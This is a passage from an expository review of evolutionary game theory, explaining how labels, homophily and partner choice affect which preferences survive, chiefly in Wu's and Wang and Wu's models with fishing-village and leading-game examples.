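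Strong homophily therefore produces no assortativity for a rare preference when both types include people with the wrong label. Wu proves that, in this case, residents can resist every rare newcomer who behaves differently if they always play the same strict equilibrium of the material game, in which any player who changed behaviour alone would be worse off. Egoists in the donation game can therefore resist such newcomers.

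The business students did better because the new ethics started in one class of 100. Students with the new ethics remained 40% of that class no matter how many other schools there were. In Wu's model, the number of residents with the wrong label grows with the whole population, so they far outnumber the newcomers.

The newcomers' disadvantage comes from being rare. Suppose that *h* is 0.8 and that newcomers cooperate only when they and their partner both carry the newcomers' label. They lose when they make up 0.1% of a population of egoists. But if they somehow reach 10%, half of the people with their label are newcomers. The newcomers then earn about 0.38 on average, while the egoists, a tenth of whom receive help because of their label, earn about 0.13.

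Wu describes self-interest as the only stable preference when both types have labelling errors, but the formal result is narrower. In games that can be solved by eliminating dominated actions, such as the donation game, any preference that leads to other behaviour fails at some error rates, though it can survive at others. Suppose residents cooperate only when both partners carry the residents' label, and defect otherwise. A rare newcomer does best by always defecting. A newcomer who carries the residents' label earns 3 from a resident who also carries it, while two residents with that label earn 2 each from one another. But if 90% of residents and only 10% of newcomers carry the label, residents earn six times as much on average. If the label were random, so that half of each type carried it, newcomers would earn more. A preference for cooperating within a label can therefore persist once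 it is common, if the label is reliable enough, even though homophily would not have helped it spread when it was rare.

#### When one or both labels are free of error

If nobody carries the wrong label, people can tell each other's preferences from their labels, and homophily by label is the same as assortativity by type. Residents can then treat newcomers badly, as in Herold and Kuzmics's model, but newcomers are partly protected because they often meet each other. In the earlier example, residents who earned 1 among themselves and defected against everyone else were safe from rare newcomers when pairs formed at random. With homophily, newcomers who cooperate with each other earn 2*h*, so they can invade when *h* is greater than 1/2. Wu shows that residents are secure at every level of homophily below 1 if they play efficiently among themselves and hold outsiders to the minmax payoff. In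 the donation game, such residents earn 2, which is more than 2*h* whenever *h* is below 1. Homophily therefore restores some of the pressure towards efficiency that discrimination had removed.

If residents sometimes carry the wrong label but newcomers never do, anyone with the residents' label must be a resident. Residents can therefore cooperate when both partners have that label and defect otherwise, without risk of helping a newcomer. Newcomers cannot gain from homophily either, because they are rare and greatly outnumbered by residents who carry the newcomers' label. Those mislabelled residents receive no help, even from people with the same preferences. Wu also finds that a population of egoists would be stable under these conditions, so accurate labelling of newcomers makes cooperation within a label possible but not inevitable.

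The position is reversed if only newcomers sometimes carry the wrong label. Newcomers with the newcomers' label can find each other through homophily, while the rest can pass as residents. In the donation game, newcomers can invade egoists at any positive level of homophily, because newcomers who cooperate when both partners have the newcomers' label earn something and egoists earn nothing. Residents who cooperate with their own label and defect against the other may also be invaded. Suppose 80% of newcomers carry the newcomers' label. The other 20% earn 3 each by exploiting residents, and the 80% earn 2*h* each by cooperating among themselves. Their average exceeds the residents' payoff of 2 when *h* is greater than 0.875. Wu proves that residents can resist invasion if efficient play is a strict equilibrium, as in the coordination game, and residents hold people with the newcomers' label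 to the minmax payoff.

Wu suggests these results may help explain why culturally distinctive minorities are more likely to face discrimination, and how connections within a community help its members resist assimilation. The comparison fits best where a minority with distinctive customs also has different preferences.

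## Choosing partners when preferences are visible

In nearly all the models so far, chance, a family, a school or a label decided who met whom. Nobody could turn a partner down or look for a better one. If people can do both, they may find their own kind without a secret handshake or a helpful pattern of meetings. "Own kind" again means people with the same preference type, and everyone can see everyone else's type.

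### Stable matching

The standard model of partner choice comes from *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013; a reprint of their 1962 article). Suppose a number of men and women have married, forming a matching. A man and a woman who are not married to each other form a blocking pair if each prefers the other to their present spouse. A matching is stable if it contains no blocking pair.

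When there are two sides, a simple procedure always leads to a stable matching. Each man proposes to his favourite woman. Each woman provisionally keeps the man she likes best among those who have proposed to her and refuses the others. The refused men then propose to their next choices, and this continues until no one is refused. The matching is stable because any man who prefers another woman to his wife has already proposed to that woman, and she refused him for someone she liked better.

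A stable matching may not exist when anyone can pair with anyone, as when students choose roommates. Suppose Ann likes Beth best, Beth likes Cara best, Cara likes Ann best, and all three put Dora last. Whoever rooms with Dora can always persuade one of the other two to switch. If Ann rooms with Dora, she can persuade Cara, who prefers her to Beth. Beth is then left with Dora and can persuade Ann, who prefers her to Cara.

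Large numbers remove this difficulty. Suppose there are 100 women with each set of tastes, and none wants to room with her double. Half of the Anns can room with Beths and half with Caras. The remaining Beths and Caras room together, and the Doras are left with each other. An Ann who rooms with a Cara would prefer a Beth, but every Beth already has either another Ann or a Cara, whom she prefers to an Ann.

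### Agreements between partners

In *Partner Choice and Morality* (2023), Wang and Wu combined stable matching with the indirect evolutionary approach. They have since changed the model considerably, including which preference types succeed in it. In the August 2026 revision, people choose partners, and each pair then plays the same two-player game. The population is so large that a stable outcome always exists.

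An outcome is stable if it meets two requirements. First, neither person in any pair can gain by behaving differently. Second, no two people could both be better off by leaving their partners and agreeing on behaviour that each would want to stick to. "Better off" refers to what people want, which may differ from their material payoff.

Partners can use chance to coordinate. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, which could describe a small business, each partner can lead or assist. If one leads and the other assists, the leader earns 4 and the assistant earns 2. If both try to lead, they earn nothing, and if both assist, neither earns more than 2. Two selfish people can toss a coin to decide who leads, so that each expects to earn 3. The loser would like to lead but has no reason to try, because the loser would then earn 0 instead of 2.

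Such an agreement is a correlated equilibrium, a concept the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device such as a coin determines a recommended action for each partner, and each does best by following the recommendation as long as the other does. A coin cannot make two selfish people help each other in the donation game, because each does better by defecting however the coin lands. Wang and Wu note that a coin toss can also stand for a long-run arrangement such as taking turns.

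The ability to change partners affects which agreements last. Two selfish people could also agree that one of them always leads and the other always assists, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement alone. But in a large population, many assistants earn 2, and any two of them can do better on average by leaving their partners, pairing up and tossing a coin to decide who leads, so only the fair agreement is stable.

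Wang and Wu add a second type to this example, people who care only about leading. A selfish person with such a partner does best by assisting, which earns 2. Again, two selfish people in this position can leave their partners, pair up, and earn 3 each by tossing a coin. In the stable outcome, selfish people pair only with each other, and those who insist on leading are left with one another and earn nothing. Matching is completely assortative, although neither type prefers its own kind.

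In the model, people can search for partners without any loss, and they compare a proposed match only with their present one, without asking what might happen next. But both people must strictly gain before they will move, so someone who is indifferent between two partners stays with the present one. Wang and Wu adopt this rule because it makes predictions robust to tiny losses from changing partners, and because a looser rule can leave some populations with no stable outcome.

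### Evolutionary dominance

Once people have settled into a stable outcome, their material payoffs determine which types spread. Wang and Wu call a preference type evolutionarily dominant if its average material payoff is at least as high as any rival's, whatever the rival's share of the population and whichever stable outcome occurs. A type is evolutionarily dominated if some rival's average payoff is at least as high as its own at every population share and in every stable outcome, and is strictly higher in at least one stable outcome at each share. A type can also be neither dominant nor dominated.

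A dominant type must therefore do at least as well as its rivals both when it makes up 99% of the population and when it makes up 1%, which Herold and Kuzmics's discriminating residents could not do.

### Four preference types

Two of the paper's examples use a game with the following payoffs. The paper gives no story for the game, but the payoffs fit two people who share a boat and some nets, and who can each fish or stay ashore to mend the nets.

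| Own payoff | Partner mends | Partner fishes |
|---|---|---|
| Mend | less than 5 | 2 |
| Fish | 8 | 3 |

A pair earns the most when one person fishes and the other mends. The fisher gets 8 and the mender gets 2, so *m*, Wang and Wu's symbol for the largest joint payoff, is 10. The two earn only 6 together if both fish, and less than 10 if both mend. Yet each person earns more by fishing, whatever the partner does. Unlike in the donation game, where a pair does best when both cooperate, the best joint outcome here gives one person four times as much as the other.

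The paper compares four preference types. As before, π(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from doing *x* when one's partner does *y*. The last three columns give each type's utility in the fishing game.

| Preference type | Utility | Fishes, partner mends | Mends, partner fishes | Both fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | π(*x*, *y*) | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Efficient | π(*x*, *y*) + π(*y*, *x*) | 10 | 10 | 6 |
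| Morally constrained selfish | π(*x*, *y*) if the joint payoff is *m*, otherwise 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Parochial efficient, with own type | π(*x*, *y*) + π(*y*, *x*) | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Parochial efficient, with another type | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Material payoffs in the model are positive, so a utility of 0 is worse than anything a person could get from an efficient match. Adding the same amount to every payoff would not change the results, because everyone has a partner.

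Efficient people want the pair to earn as much as possible and don't mind who gets it. Morally constrained selfish people place no value on any outcome that wastes something, but among the rest they want the largest share for themselves. They don't care what type their partner is.

Parochial efficient people have the same goal as the efficient type, but only when their partner is of their own type. With anyone else, they get no satisfaction whatever happens. This bias is strong but not hostile. Unlike Herold and Kuzmics's discriminating types, parochial efficient people don't want to harm or help outsiders, and would rather not be matched with them.

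### Why two types never fall behind

Wang and Wu prove that the morally constrained selfish type and the parochial efficient type are evolutionarily dominant in every game of this kind. Both proofs use the fact that no pair can earn more than *m* together, so the population cannot average more than *m*/2 per person. If one type averages at least *m*/2, its rival cannot average more than *m*/2, because the population average would then exceed *m*/2. The remaining step is to show that each of the two types reaches an average of *m*/2.

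Two morally constrained selfish people in the fishing game can toss a coin to decide who fishes. The loser would earn 3 instead of 2 by fishing too, but people of this type get no utility from the waste of both fishing. So the loser mends, and each person has an expected payoff of 5 before the toss. If an appreciable number of these people were earning less than 5 in their current matches, any two of them could leave, pair up and toss a coin, and both would gain. So in a stable outcome, almost everyone of this type earns at least 5.

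Other games may have several efficient combinations of actions, and a person might break an agreement by switching to one that gives them a higher payoff. Wang and Wu show that two people of this type can always find an efficient agreement that neither wants to break. Wang and Wu start with an equilibrium in which the two choose independently, then discard the inefficient combinations. In the fishing game, each person in this equilibrium fishes 80% of the time, so both often fish at once. A device that redraws from the equilibrium until exactly one person fishes gives each an even chance of fishing, which is equivalent to the coin toss.

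The parochial efficient type reaches *m*/2 by a different route. Anyone of this type with an outside partner has a utility of 0. Two such people could leave their partners and work together efficiently, which would give each a utility of 10, so in a stable outcome people of this type pair only with each other. These pairs must also be efficient, because members of wasteful pairs would have a utility below 10 and could leave and do better together. Every pair therefore earns 10, and the type averages 5 per person.

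This proof works without a coin toss. Some parochial efficient people might fish every day and earn 8 while others mend every day and earn 2, and the menders would be content because they value their partner's payoff as much as their own. The payoff a mender gives up goes to someone with the same preferences, so the type as a whole loses nothing. Wang and Wu describe parochialism as selfishness at the level of the group, though the "group" here is everyone with the same preference type.

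Newton obtained a similar result earlier by assuming that parochial people match only with each other, whereas here they do so because they prefer to.

Parochial efficient people rule out many possible partners, like the townsman who would deal only with people who spoke his language. They lose nothing by this in the model, because finding a partner takes no time, even for a type that makes up 1% of the population, and outsiders offer nothing that insiders lack. Group size and search costs can make ruling out partners a disadvantage.

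### How selfish people fall behind

The selfish and efficient types do less well. Suppose a fishing village contains selfish people and parochial efficient people. The parochial people pair with each other, toss a coin to decide who fishes, and earn 5 each on average. Selfish people would like to fish while a parochial partner mended, but no parochial person would accept them. The selfish people therefore pair with each other, and since fishing is always better for the individual, both fish and earn 3 each.

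Tossing a coin does not help the selfish pair, because the one who was supposed to mend would fish anyway. Changing partners does not help either, because every other selfish person would do the same. The parochial people earn 5 and the selfish people 3 whatever the share of each type, so even a few parochial newcomers could invade a selfish village.

Selfishness loses in this example because selfish pairs play inefficiently, so it need not lose in every game. Wang and Wu show that the selfish type is dominant if some correlated equilibrium between selfish people is efficient, and dominated if none is. In the leading-and-assisting game, selfish people reach the ceiling of 3 by flipping a coin. They also reach the ceiling in Robson's coordination game, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. There, selfish people who can choose their partners can escape mutual defection just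 by agreeing to pair up and cooperate, without a secret handshake.

### How efficient people are open to exploitation

Efficient people reliably avoid waste, but they can end up with less than half of what they produce. In the paper's next example, they share the village with morally constrained selfish people. An efficient person is willing to mend every day while a morally constrained selfish partner fishes. The efficient person earns only 2 and the partner earns 8, but the pair's total of 10 is all the efficient person wants, and neither wants to leave.

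Suppose there are 1,000 people of each type. If 200 efficient people mend for morally constrained selfish partners and everyone else pairs with their own type and tosses a coin, the efficient people average 4.4 and the morally constrained selfish people average 5.6. This outcome is stable. No efficient person can gain by changing partners, because they all have the highest possible utility. Two morally constrained selfish people cannot both gain by pairing with each other, because they already have at least 5 each and would have only 10 to share.

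It is uncertain how often such exploitation would occur. The outcome with no mixed pairs is also stable, and there the two types do equally well. Efficient people who are indifferent stay where they are, so we cannot use the model to predict which of the two outcomes will occur. But in this game the efficient type never does better than its rival and sometimes does worse.

A slight preference for their own type would protect them. In the March 2025 version, Wang and Wu considered people who want the largest joint payoff with any partner but get a bonus from a partner of the same type. If the bonus is 0.1, someone who mends for a partner of another type has a utility of 10, but would have 10.1 with an efficient partner of the same type. Two such people would therefore leave their partners for each other. When everyone can see everyone's preferences, any positive bonus is enough.

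No protection is necessary if efficient play always gives both partners equal payoffs. Wang and Wu prove that the efficient type is then dominant too. The donation game meets this condition. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, two cooperators earn 4 together, while a cooperator and a defector earn 2 together. Efficient people cooperate with anyone, because helping always raises the pair's total. But two efficient people who are each matched with an egoist will leave their partners for each other, because they prefer a total of 4 to a total of 2. They then earn 2 each, while the egoists, left with one another, earn nothing.

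When people can see each other's preferences and change partners, those who would help anyone survive in the game that egoists won in the baseline. They end up almost entirely with each other because others are worse partners, not because they prefer their own kind for its own sake.

### Bias without efficiency

A preference for one's own kind also does not protect a type whose members waste potential material gains. Wang and Wu consider the self-enforcing agreement that gives two people of the same type the highest sum of utilities. If that agreement is materially inefficient, the type is evolutionarily dominated. The rival in the proof is the parochial efficient type, whose members keep to themselves and earn *m*/2 per person. Members of the inefficient type can settle on their favourite agreement and earn less. They do not re-pair, because by their own standards they could not do better.

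Suppose some people in the fishing village are selfish and also get utility only from partners of their own type. They avoid everyone else just as strictly as parochial efficient people do. But when they pair up, both fish and earn 3 each. They are dominated in this game even though outsiders cannot exploit them.

Herold and Kuzmics concluded instead that a wasteful society could protect itself by discriminating against newcomers. That protection depended on random meetings. Newcomers who can choose their partners never have to meet a resident, so they can cooperate with each other no matter how rare they are or how hostile the residents are.

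Most forms of altruism also fail. Someone who values a partner's gain at 80% of their own would not give up 1 so that the partner could gain 1.2, because they value that gain at only 0.96. But if both partners made this sacrifice, each would end up 0.2 better off. For any weight below 100%, there is some game in which two such altruists fail to do what is best for the pair, and parochial efficient people can then outperform them.

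Partner choice also raises the amount that residents must earn to hold off newcomers. In Wang and Wu's example, two people who behave alike can earn at most 3 each, and either would then be worse off changing behaviour alone. That is enough to make some preferences stable in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, where pairs form at random. But another combination of behaviours gives one partner 8 and the other 2. Newcomers who seek each other out and divide these roles average 5, so residents who earn 3 can no longer hold them off.

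### Whether the bias is necessary

These results support parochialism less than the word "dominant" suggests. Morally constrained selfish people do just as well as parochial efficient people in every game, without favoring their own group. They protect themselves from exploitation by insisting on a fair share of the gains, and will work with anyone who gives them one.

However, their success depends on the coin. In the March 2025 version, Wang and Wu required each pair to play a Nash equilibrium, in which partners choose independently and each does best given what the other does. One morally constrained selfish partner could then fish and earn 8 while the other mended and earned 2. They could also each fish 80% of the time, but they would waste so many days that each would have a utility of only 1.6. A mender would therefore be stuck with 2, because if two menders left to form a new pair,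 one of them would have to mend again.

A rival type could take advantage of this if its members divided the roles efficiently among themselves and insisted on fishing whenever they had an outside partner. They would average 5 with each other and earn 8 from each outsider who mends for them. Wang and Wu accordingly found that, in that version, every preference that ignores the partner's type is unstable in games where efficient play always gives the two partners unequal payoffs. These preferences include selfishness, altruism and the moral preference of Alger and Weibull. Parochial efficient people avoid this problem because they leave any outside partner and do not mind mending for their own type.

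Whether parochialism has an advantage over the best unbiased preference thus depends on whether partners can share an unequal arrangement fairly. Two people who fish together every day can easily take turns in the better role. Sharing fairly is harder if each role requires years of training, or if the pair will work together only once and has no money both trust. A preference for one's own type is more useful in those cases, at least among the preferences the two versions of the model compare.

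Even when parochial efficient people do as well as everyone else, selection doesn't favor them. Suppose another type never wants to pair with them and behaves among its own members exactly as they do among theirs. Both types then earn *m*/2, and selection cannot reduce the share of either. Parochial efficient newcomers have an advantage over a selfish fishing village, but for the same reason they have none over a morally constrained selfish one, where they could spread only by chance.

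Several such types can coexist. Wang and Wu also consider populations with more than two types, and ask whether a small enough group of newcomers of any one type could earn more than any of the resident types. They cannot if every resident is either morally constrained selfish or parochial efficient, in whatever proportions. The argument again uses the ceiling. Every resident type averages at least *m*/2, so newcomers cannot average more.

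A fishing village could therefore contain two parochial types, one with 40% of the people and the other with 30%, while the remaining 30% would work with anyone who agreed to a fair division. Everyone would earn 5 on average. Both parochial types would want the largest joint payoff and differ only in whom they wanted it with. Neither would gain materially by merging, so the division between them could last indefinitely. The model also allows stable populations of types that prefer each other to their own kind.

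Stable matching describes which partnerships people might end up in, and the paper does not model how they get there. Wang and Wu expect that parochial efficient types would also succeed in a model that follows people over time. They cite work by S. Nageeb Ali and Ce Liu suggesting that people whose interests coincide perfectly reach the best outcome for all of them in any stable process of forming and leaving partnerships. Two parochial efficient people have such interests once they have found each other, but two morally constrained selfish people do not, because each would rather fish.

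The two types would be hard to tell apart by watching them work, because both can form efficient pairs and divide the gains equally. Wang and Wu propose an experiment in which people talk about how they intend to behave and pair up by mutual consent. Once the pairs have settled, the researchers would give each person the same choices about money for their partner and for someone else. Caring more about the total when the partner is involved would be evidence of parochial efficiency. It would be weaker evidence of an evolved preference for one's own type, since people may also grow fond of a partner who has treated them well.

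The proofs do not carry over to visible groups. Suppose some villagers want the largest joint payoff only with partners who speak their language, whatever those partners want. A selfish person who speaks it could pair with one of them, fish every day and earn 8. The villager would mend, earn 2 and not want to leave, because the partner speaks the right language and the pair earns 10. Selfish speakers of their own language could therefore exploit these villagers, though speakers of other languages could not. Parochial efficient people in Wang and Wu's model are protected because they accept only partners who want exactly what they want.

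## Choosing partners when preferences are hidden

When people meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences, egoists usually win. In the August 2026 revision of their model, Wang and Wu find that when people can choose their partners, parochial efficient people, who want the largest joint payoff but only with partners of their own preference type, still never fall behind, even though they cannot tell who shares their type. Morally constrained selfish people, who did just as well when preferences were visible, sometimes fall behind when preferences are hidden.

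### Labels that arise with the matching

In this part of the model, people know their own type but see only other people's labels. They also know what share of the people with each label belongs to each type. Visible differences count as different labels only if they reveal something about type, so any two labels differ in these shares. People care about labels only for the information they carry about type.

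Wu's labels were fixed marks such as language and origin. Here the labels also reflect what people can infer from who pairs with whom and how each pair behaves. If villagers who mend nets are more often selfish than those who fish, "mender" and "fisher" are separate labels. A stable outcome therefore includes a set of labels as well as a set of pairs. There may be one label for everybody, a separate label for each type, or anything in between. If people can recognise a tenth of each type on sight, those individuals must have labels that identify them, but the rest may share one. Wang and Wu's results hold however much people know at the start, as long as some types remain hidden.

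A stable matching does not necessarily reveal hidden types. *Incomplete Information and Matching of Likes* (2025) models firms and workers in a setting where everyone knows the firms' types, but each firm knows only its own worker's type. Many matchings in this model are stable even though they reveal as little as possible. Whether types are revealed depends on whether people will leave a partner for someone whose type they don't know.

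### Proposals to unknown partners

As before, an outcome is stable if all partners want to keep their agreements and no two people would leave their partners for each other. Such a pair is harder to define when types are hidden. Suppose a woman announces her own type, the type she is looking for, and how each partner should behave. Anyone with the right label can accept, including someone of another type who is lying. Wang and Wu call the people she is looking for the targeted type. Her proposal upsets the outcome, or "blocks" it, if it meets three requirements:

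1. Each of the two targeted people does best by following the agreement, provided that the other follows it.
2. Each is strictly better off than in their present match.
3. Both of these remain true even if untargeted people with the same label also accept, and however those people behave.

Each targeted person can believe the other's promise because the other would want to keep it, so nobody has to prove anything or sacrifice anything to send a signal.

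In one of Wang and Wu's examples, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 3 each. If only one person cooperates, that person earns 1 and the defector earns 5. Half the population is selfish, and the other half is efficient, meaning they care about the pair's total. Everyone has the same label and everyone defects, so each pair's total is 6. An efficient person then proposes mutual cooperation to another efficient person. If selfish people accept too and then defect, a proposer who cooperates has an even chance of a total of 8 or 6, which averages 7. Defecting would bring a total of 6 with either partner, so the proposer still prefers to cooperate, and the proposal is a block.

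Making this proposal can lower the proposer's material payoff. The proposer earns 4 from a cooperator and 1 from a defector, which averages 2.5 instead of 3. But efficient and selfish people cannot keep sharing a label in this game. Everyone with the same label follows the same agreements, and selfish people only follow agreements to defect. Efficient people who shared their label would have to defect too, and could always gain by making the same proposal. In a stable outcome, the two types therefore have separate labels, and efficient people earn 4 while selfish people earn 3.

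The third requirement is deliberately strict. If untargeted people had to behave rationally, their behaviour might reveal who they were, and their partners might then change their plans. The model would need further assumptions about how people foresee this. The strict requirement also means that fewer blocks qualify, so more outcomes are stable and it is harder for a type to do well in all of them.

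*Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025) describes two other definitions of stability. In one, taking part in a block makes it common certainty that both people gain. The other specifies what people believe when someone departs from the existing matching. *Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (2025) argues that stability with hidden types need not rest on aversion to uncertainty, and notes that an earlier theory of blocking left out the credible acquisition of information. If people could check each other's types before leaving a partner, they could more easily escape the bad matches in the next example.

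### Why morally constrained selfish people stay

The example uses the game in which the partner who leads earns 4 and the one who assists earns 2. If both lead, they earn nothing. Morally constrained selfish people value only outcomes with the largest joint payoff, here 6, and want as much of it as they can get. The rival type wants the largest joint payoff when paired with its own type but insists on leading when paired with anyone else. Suppose 1,000 people have settled into the following outcome, in which every assistant works for a leader.

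| Label | Morally constrained selfish people | Rivals | Material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 200 | 300 | 2 |
| Leader | 0 | 500 | 4 |

The morally constrained selfish assistants would like to find each other and toss a coin to decide who leads. If only they accepted such proposals, each would expect 3. But rivals among the assistants can accept too, and then lead whatever the coin says. With such a partner, a morally constrained selfish person earns 2 if the coin says to assist and nothing if it says to lead, or 1 on average. If *q* is the share of their own type behind the label, the proposal is worth

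3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*.

Here *q* is 0.4, so leaving is worth 1.8 and staying is worth 2. They stay whenever *q* is below one half.

The rivals would have good reason to interfere, because they get a utility of 6 from assisting a leader of their own type but would get 8 from leading someone of another type.

No other agreement would help. Someone told to lead could expect at most 4*q*, or 1.6, and someone told to assist at most 2, so no mixture of the two is worth more than 2. The morally constrained selfish assistants can't do better with a different leader either, since all the leaders insist on leading them. They would leave at once if types were visible, but because types are hidden, they stay and earn 2 each, while the rivals average 3.25.

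Wang and Wu generalise the example. When types are hidden, the morally constrained selfish type is evolutionarily dominated if there is only one efficient combination of actions, apart from swapping roles, and it pays the two partners unequally. This condition holds in the fishing game and the two-person volunteer's dilemma, in which one person must take on a task that benefits both.

The rival does not need to be common to earn more on average. Suppose a fishing village has 6,300 morally constrained selfish people and 700 rivals, who insist on fishing when their partner is of another type. In one stable outcome, 100 morally constrained selfish people and 300 rivals mend nets for the other 400 rivals. The remaining 6,200 morally constrained selfish people share a separate label, toss coins to decide who fishes, and earn 5 each on average. They will not partner with any of the 400 menders,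 because three quarters of those menders are rivals who would insist on fishing. Overall, morally constrained selfish people average about 4.95 and rivals about 5.43.

This disadvantage is less serious than the word "dominated" suggests. Only 100 of the 6,300 are trapped, and the village has another stable outcome in which the types keep apart and both average 5. The model does not predict which outcome will occur. The rival's preference is also unusual, and Wang and Wu constructed it for the proof. Still, parochial efficient people are safer because such a rival can never harm them.

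### Why parochial efficient people leave

Suppose instead that the 200 trapped assistants are parochial efficient. They get no utility from their current matches because all the leaders are of another type. If two of them target each other and propose a coin toss, each gets a utility of 6 if the partner is of their own type and 0 if the partner is a rival, whatever the rival does. The proposal is worth at least 6*q*, or 2.4, so they leave, and they would do so even if only one assistant in a thousand were of their own type.

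This can leave the parochial people materially worse off. If rivals join in and always lead, the parochial people earn an average of 1.8, the same payoff that kept the morally constrained selfish people from leaving. The parochial people leave anyway because they don't count the loss. In the March 2025 version, Wang and Wu describe this as a form of commitment. They credit the economist Robert Frank with first pointing out, in 1987, that evolution can favour people who commit themselves and can identify others who do.

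Wang and Wu prove that the parochial efficient type is evolutionarily dominant in every game of this kind, even when types are hidden.

First, matching is perfectly assortative by label, at least for every label that may hide a parochial efficient person. Suppose people behind a label with 40% parochial efficient people were paired with people behind a label with 10%. A parochial efficient person behind the first label would have a utility of at most 0.1*m*, where *m* is the largest joint payoff. Two such people could target each other and expect at least 0.4*m*, so they would leave their current partners.

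The second is that every pair behind such a label plays efficiently. If some pairs behind the 40% label wasted part of what they could earn, their parochial efficient members would have a utility below 0.4*m*. These members too could target each other, propose an efficient agreement and expect at least 0.4*m*.

All the pairs with such a label therefore produce *m*, so the people in them earn *m*/2 on average. Parochial efficient people also average *m*/2, because they fill the better and worse roles in the same proportions as everyone else with their label. If they didn't, the roles would reveal something about types and would count as separate labels. Since the whole population cannot average more than *m*/2, no rival can do better.

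Wanting only one's own type is not enough without the concern for efficiency. In the March 2025 version, which has no coin tosses, Wang and Wu also consider selfish people who get utility only from their own type. Such people do well when types are visible if the equilibria that are best for the worse-off partner are efficient, but this condition no longer guarantees success when types are hidden. For that case, Wang and Wu prove that the type is stable under the stronger condition that every Nash equilibrium of the material game is efficient.

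### What a mimic gains

In Robson's secret handshake story, mimics earned 3 while honest users earned 2. But a mimic who shares a label with parochial efficient people earns *m*/2 on average, the same as they do.

In the donation game, an egoist cannot share a label with parochial efficient people, because everyone with that label would have to keep an agreement to cooperate and the egoist would break it. A mimic also cannot do better by taking the better role more often, because people could then infer something from the role. But a mimic who keeps efficient agreements can continue to share the label, and parochial efficient people may be unable to separate themselves from the mimic.

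Suppose everyone in the fishing village has the same label, 40% of the people are parochial efficient, and the rest want the largest joint payoff with anyone. They all form efficient pairs. A parochial efficient person has an expected utility of 4, and would have 10 with a partner who was certain to be of the same type. But everyone might accept a proposal to form such pairs, and the proposal would then be worth only 4, so it does not block the existing matching. Parochial efficient people may therefore spend their lives with partners they would reject if they knew their preferences. Matching is assortative by label but not by preference type, and selection favours neither type because both earn 5 on average.

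This protection against mimics depends on counting payoffs only after people have settled into stable pairs. Robson's mimics could exploit every partner they met, because people met at random and could not leave. In Wang and Wu's model, whatever a cheat gains before others find out has no effect on evolution. If cheats could keep moving to new partners who didn't know their history, mimicry could become profitable again.

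### How much rests on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that people place no value on outsiders' payoffs. When types are visible, people who value the joint payoff with any partner need only a small bonus for partners of their own type to be protected. But in the March 2025 version, Wang and Wu prove that when types are hidden and every efficient agreement gives the partners unequal payoffs, a type with such a bonus is unstable, however large the bonus.

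The same difficulty arises with the 200 trapped assistants, even though they can toss coins. If they value the joint payoff whoever their partner is, they get a utility of 6 from their present matches. Suppose the bonus is 1. A coin toss then brings 7 with a partner of their own type, but only 3 on average with a rival who always leads. With *q* at 0.4, leaving gives an expected utility of 4.6, so they stay. They would leave if the bonus were above 4.5. If only 10% of the assistants were of their own type, the bonus would have to exceed 27, and any given bonus is too small if that share is low enough.

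If the assistants valued joint payoffs with outsiders at 1% of their value with insiders, rather than at zero, they would still leave as long as their own type made up more than about 0.5% of the people behind the label. Near-total indifference to outsiders may therefore be almost as effective as total indifference, but a mild preference for insiders is much less effective.

The model also assumes a very large population. Two people can leave together only if their types and positions each make up some positive share of the population, since otherwise they could not find each other. The result therefore covers a newcomer type that makes up 0.1% of a huge population, but not a single newcomer. A large population also ensures that gains and losses even out. An individual parochial efficient person may mend nets for life and earn 2. In a village of ten people, that type could by chance get most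 of the worse roles.

A tiny loss of utility from changing partners would not affect the result, but a larger one could. Suppose changing partners takes away 1 unit of utility in the leading game. Parochial efficient people with outside partners would then leave only if 6*q* were greater than 1, meaning their own type made up more than a sixth of the people behind their label. Sorting by label would also become less exact. People behind a label with 40% parochial efficient people could keep assisting people behind a label with 30%, because moving would raise a parochial efficient person's utility by only 0.6. As a result, parochial efficient people could earn less than *m*/2 on average.

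It is also unclear how people would reach a stable outcome. In the March 2025 version, Wang and Wu warn that forming and leaving partnerships may never settle into a stable pattern, and that real partnerships involve delays and obstacles. *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* cites a more encouraging 1990 result by Alvin Roth and John Vande Vate, that from any matching, some sequence of moves by blocking pairs leads to a stable one. But this does not mean that every sequence does, or that people learn each other's types along the way.

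The preference is also unusual. Parochial efficient people want a partner who shares their preference, which is for the largest joint payoff only with a partner who shares it too, and so on without end. In their 2023 version, Wang and Wu treat this regress as a basis for a collective sense of "we". But it also makes what people want depend on their partner's preference, which they cannot see and may never learn. Someone who wants the largest joint payoff with every partner is just as efficient, but counts as an outsider.

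Such a preference may be harder to acquire or act on than a simpler one. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that the costs of learning and carrying out strategies may play a critical role in evolution. Parochial efficient people are only as successful as efficient people who share their label, so even a small cost of conditioning on a partner's type would give the simpler type the advantage in that outcome.

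### Labels and ethnic groups

None of this shows that selection favours a bias towards a visible ethnic group. Parochial efficient people are not attached to any group label, so they would leave a partner from their own ethnic group for a foreigner if they learned that only the foreigner shared their preference type.

Suppose a town has two language groups, and 40% of the people in each are parochial efficient. People then can't infer anyone's preference type from language, so parochial efficient people have no reason to care which language a partner speaks. Now suppose the share is 60% in one group and 20% in the other, and people know nothing else about each other. Language is now a label, so everyone pairs within their own group. This would look like ethnic bias, but speakers of the first language avoid speakers of the second only because they are less likely to be parochial efficient.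 Parochial efficient speakers of the second language would be glad to pair with speakers of the first. If people could learn more about individuals, pairs could form across languages.

A preference for the group itself would not have the same effect. Suppose the 200 trapped assistants wanted the largest joint payoff with anyone who spoke their language, and the leaders all spoke it. The assistants would then be as content as the villagers who mended nets for selfish speakers of their own language, and they would stay.

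## Cooperation between two visible groups

People who will work with anyone who speaks their language, whatever that person wants, are loyal to a visible group. Such a preference can last only if the behaviour it produces does at least as well as egoism and kindness to everyone. Bilancini and colleagues study this using the donation game and the four rules of the baseline, where random meetings led everyone to egoism, but "own kind" now means the visible group. Group sizes are fixed and nobody can change group, so only the behaviour within each group evolves.

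### Payoffs when people sort by strategy

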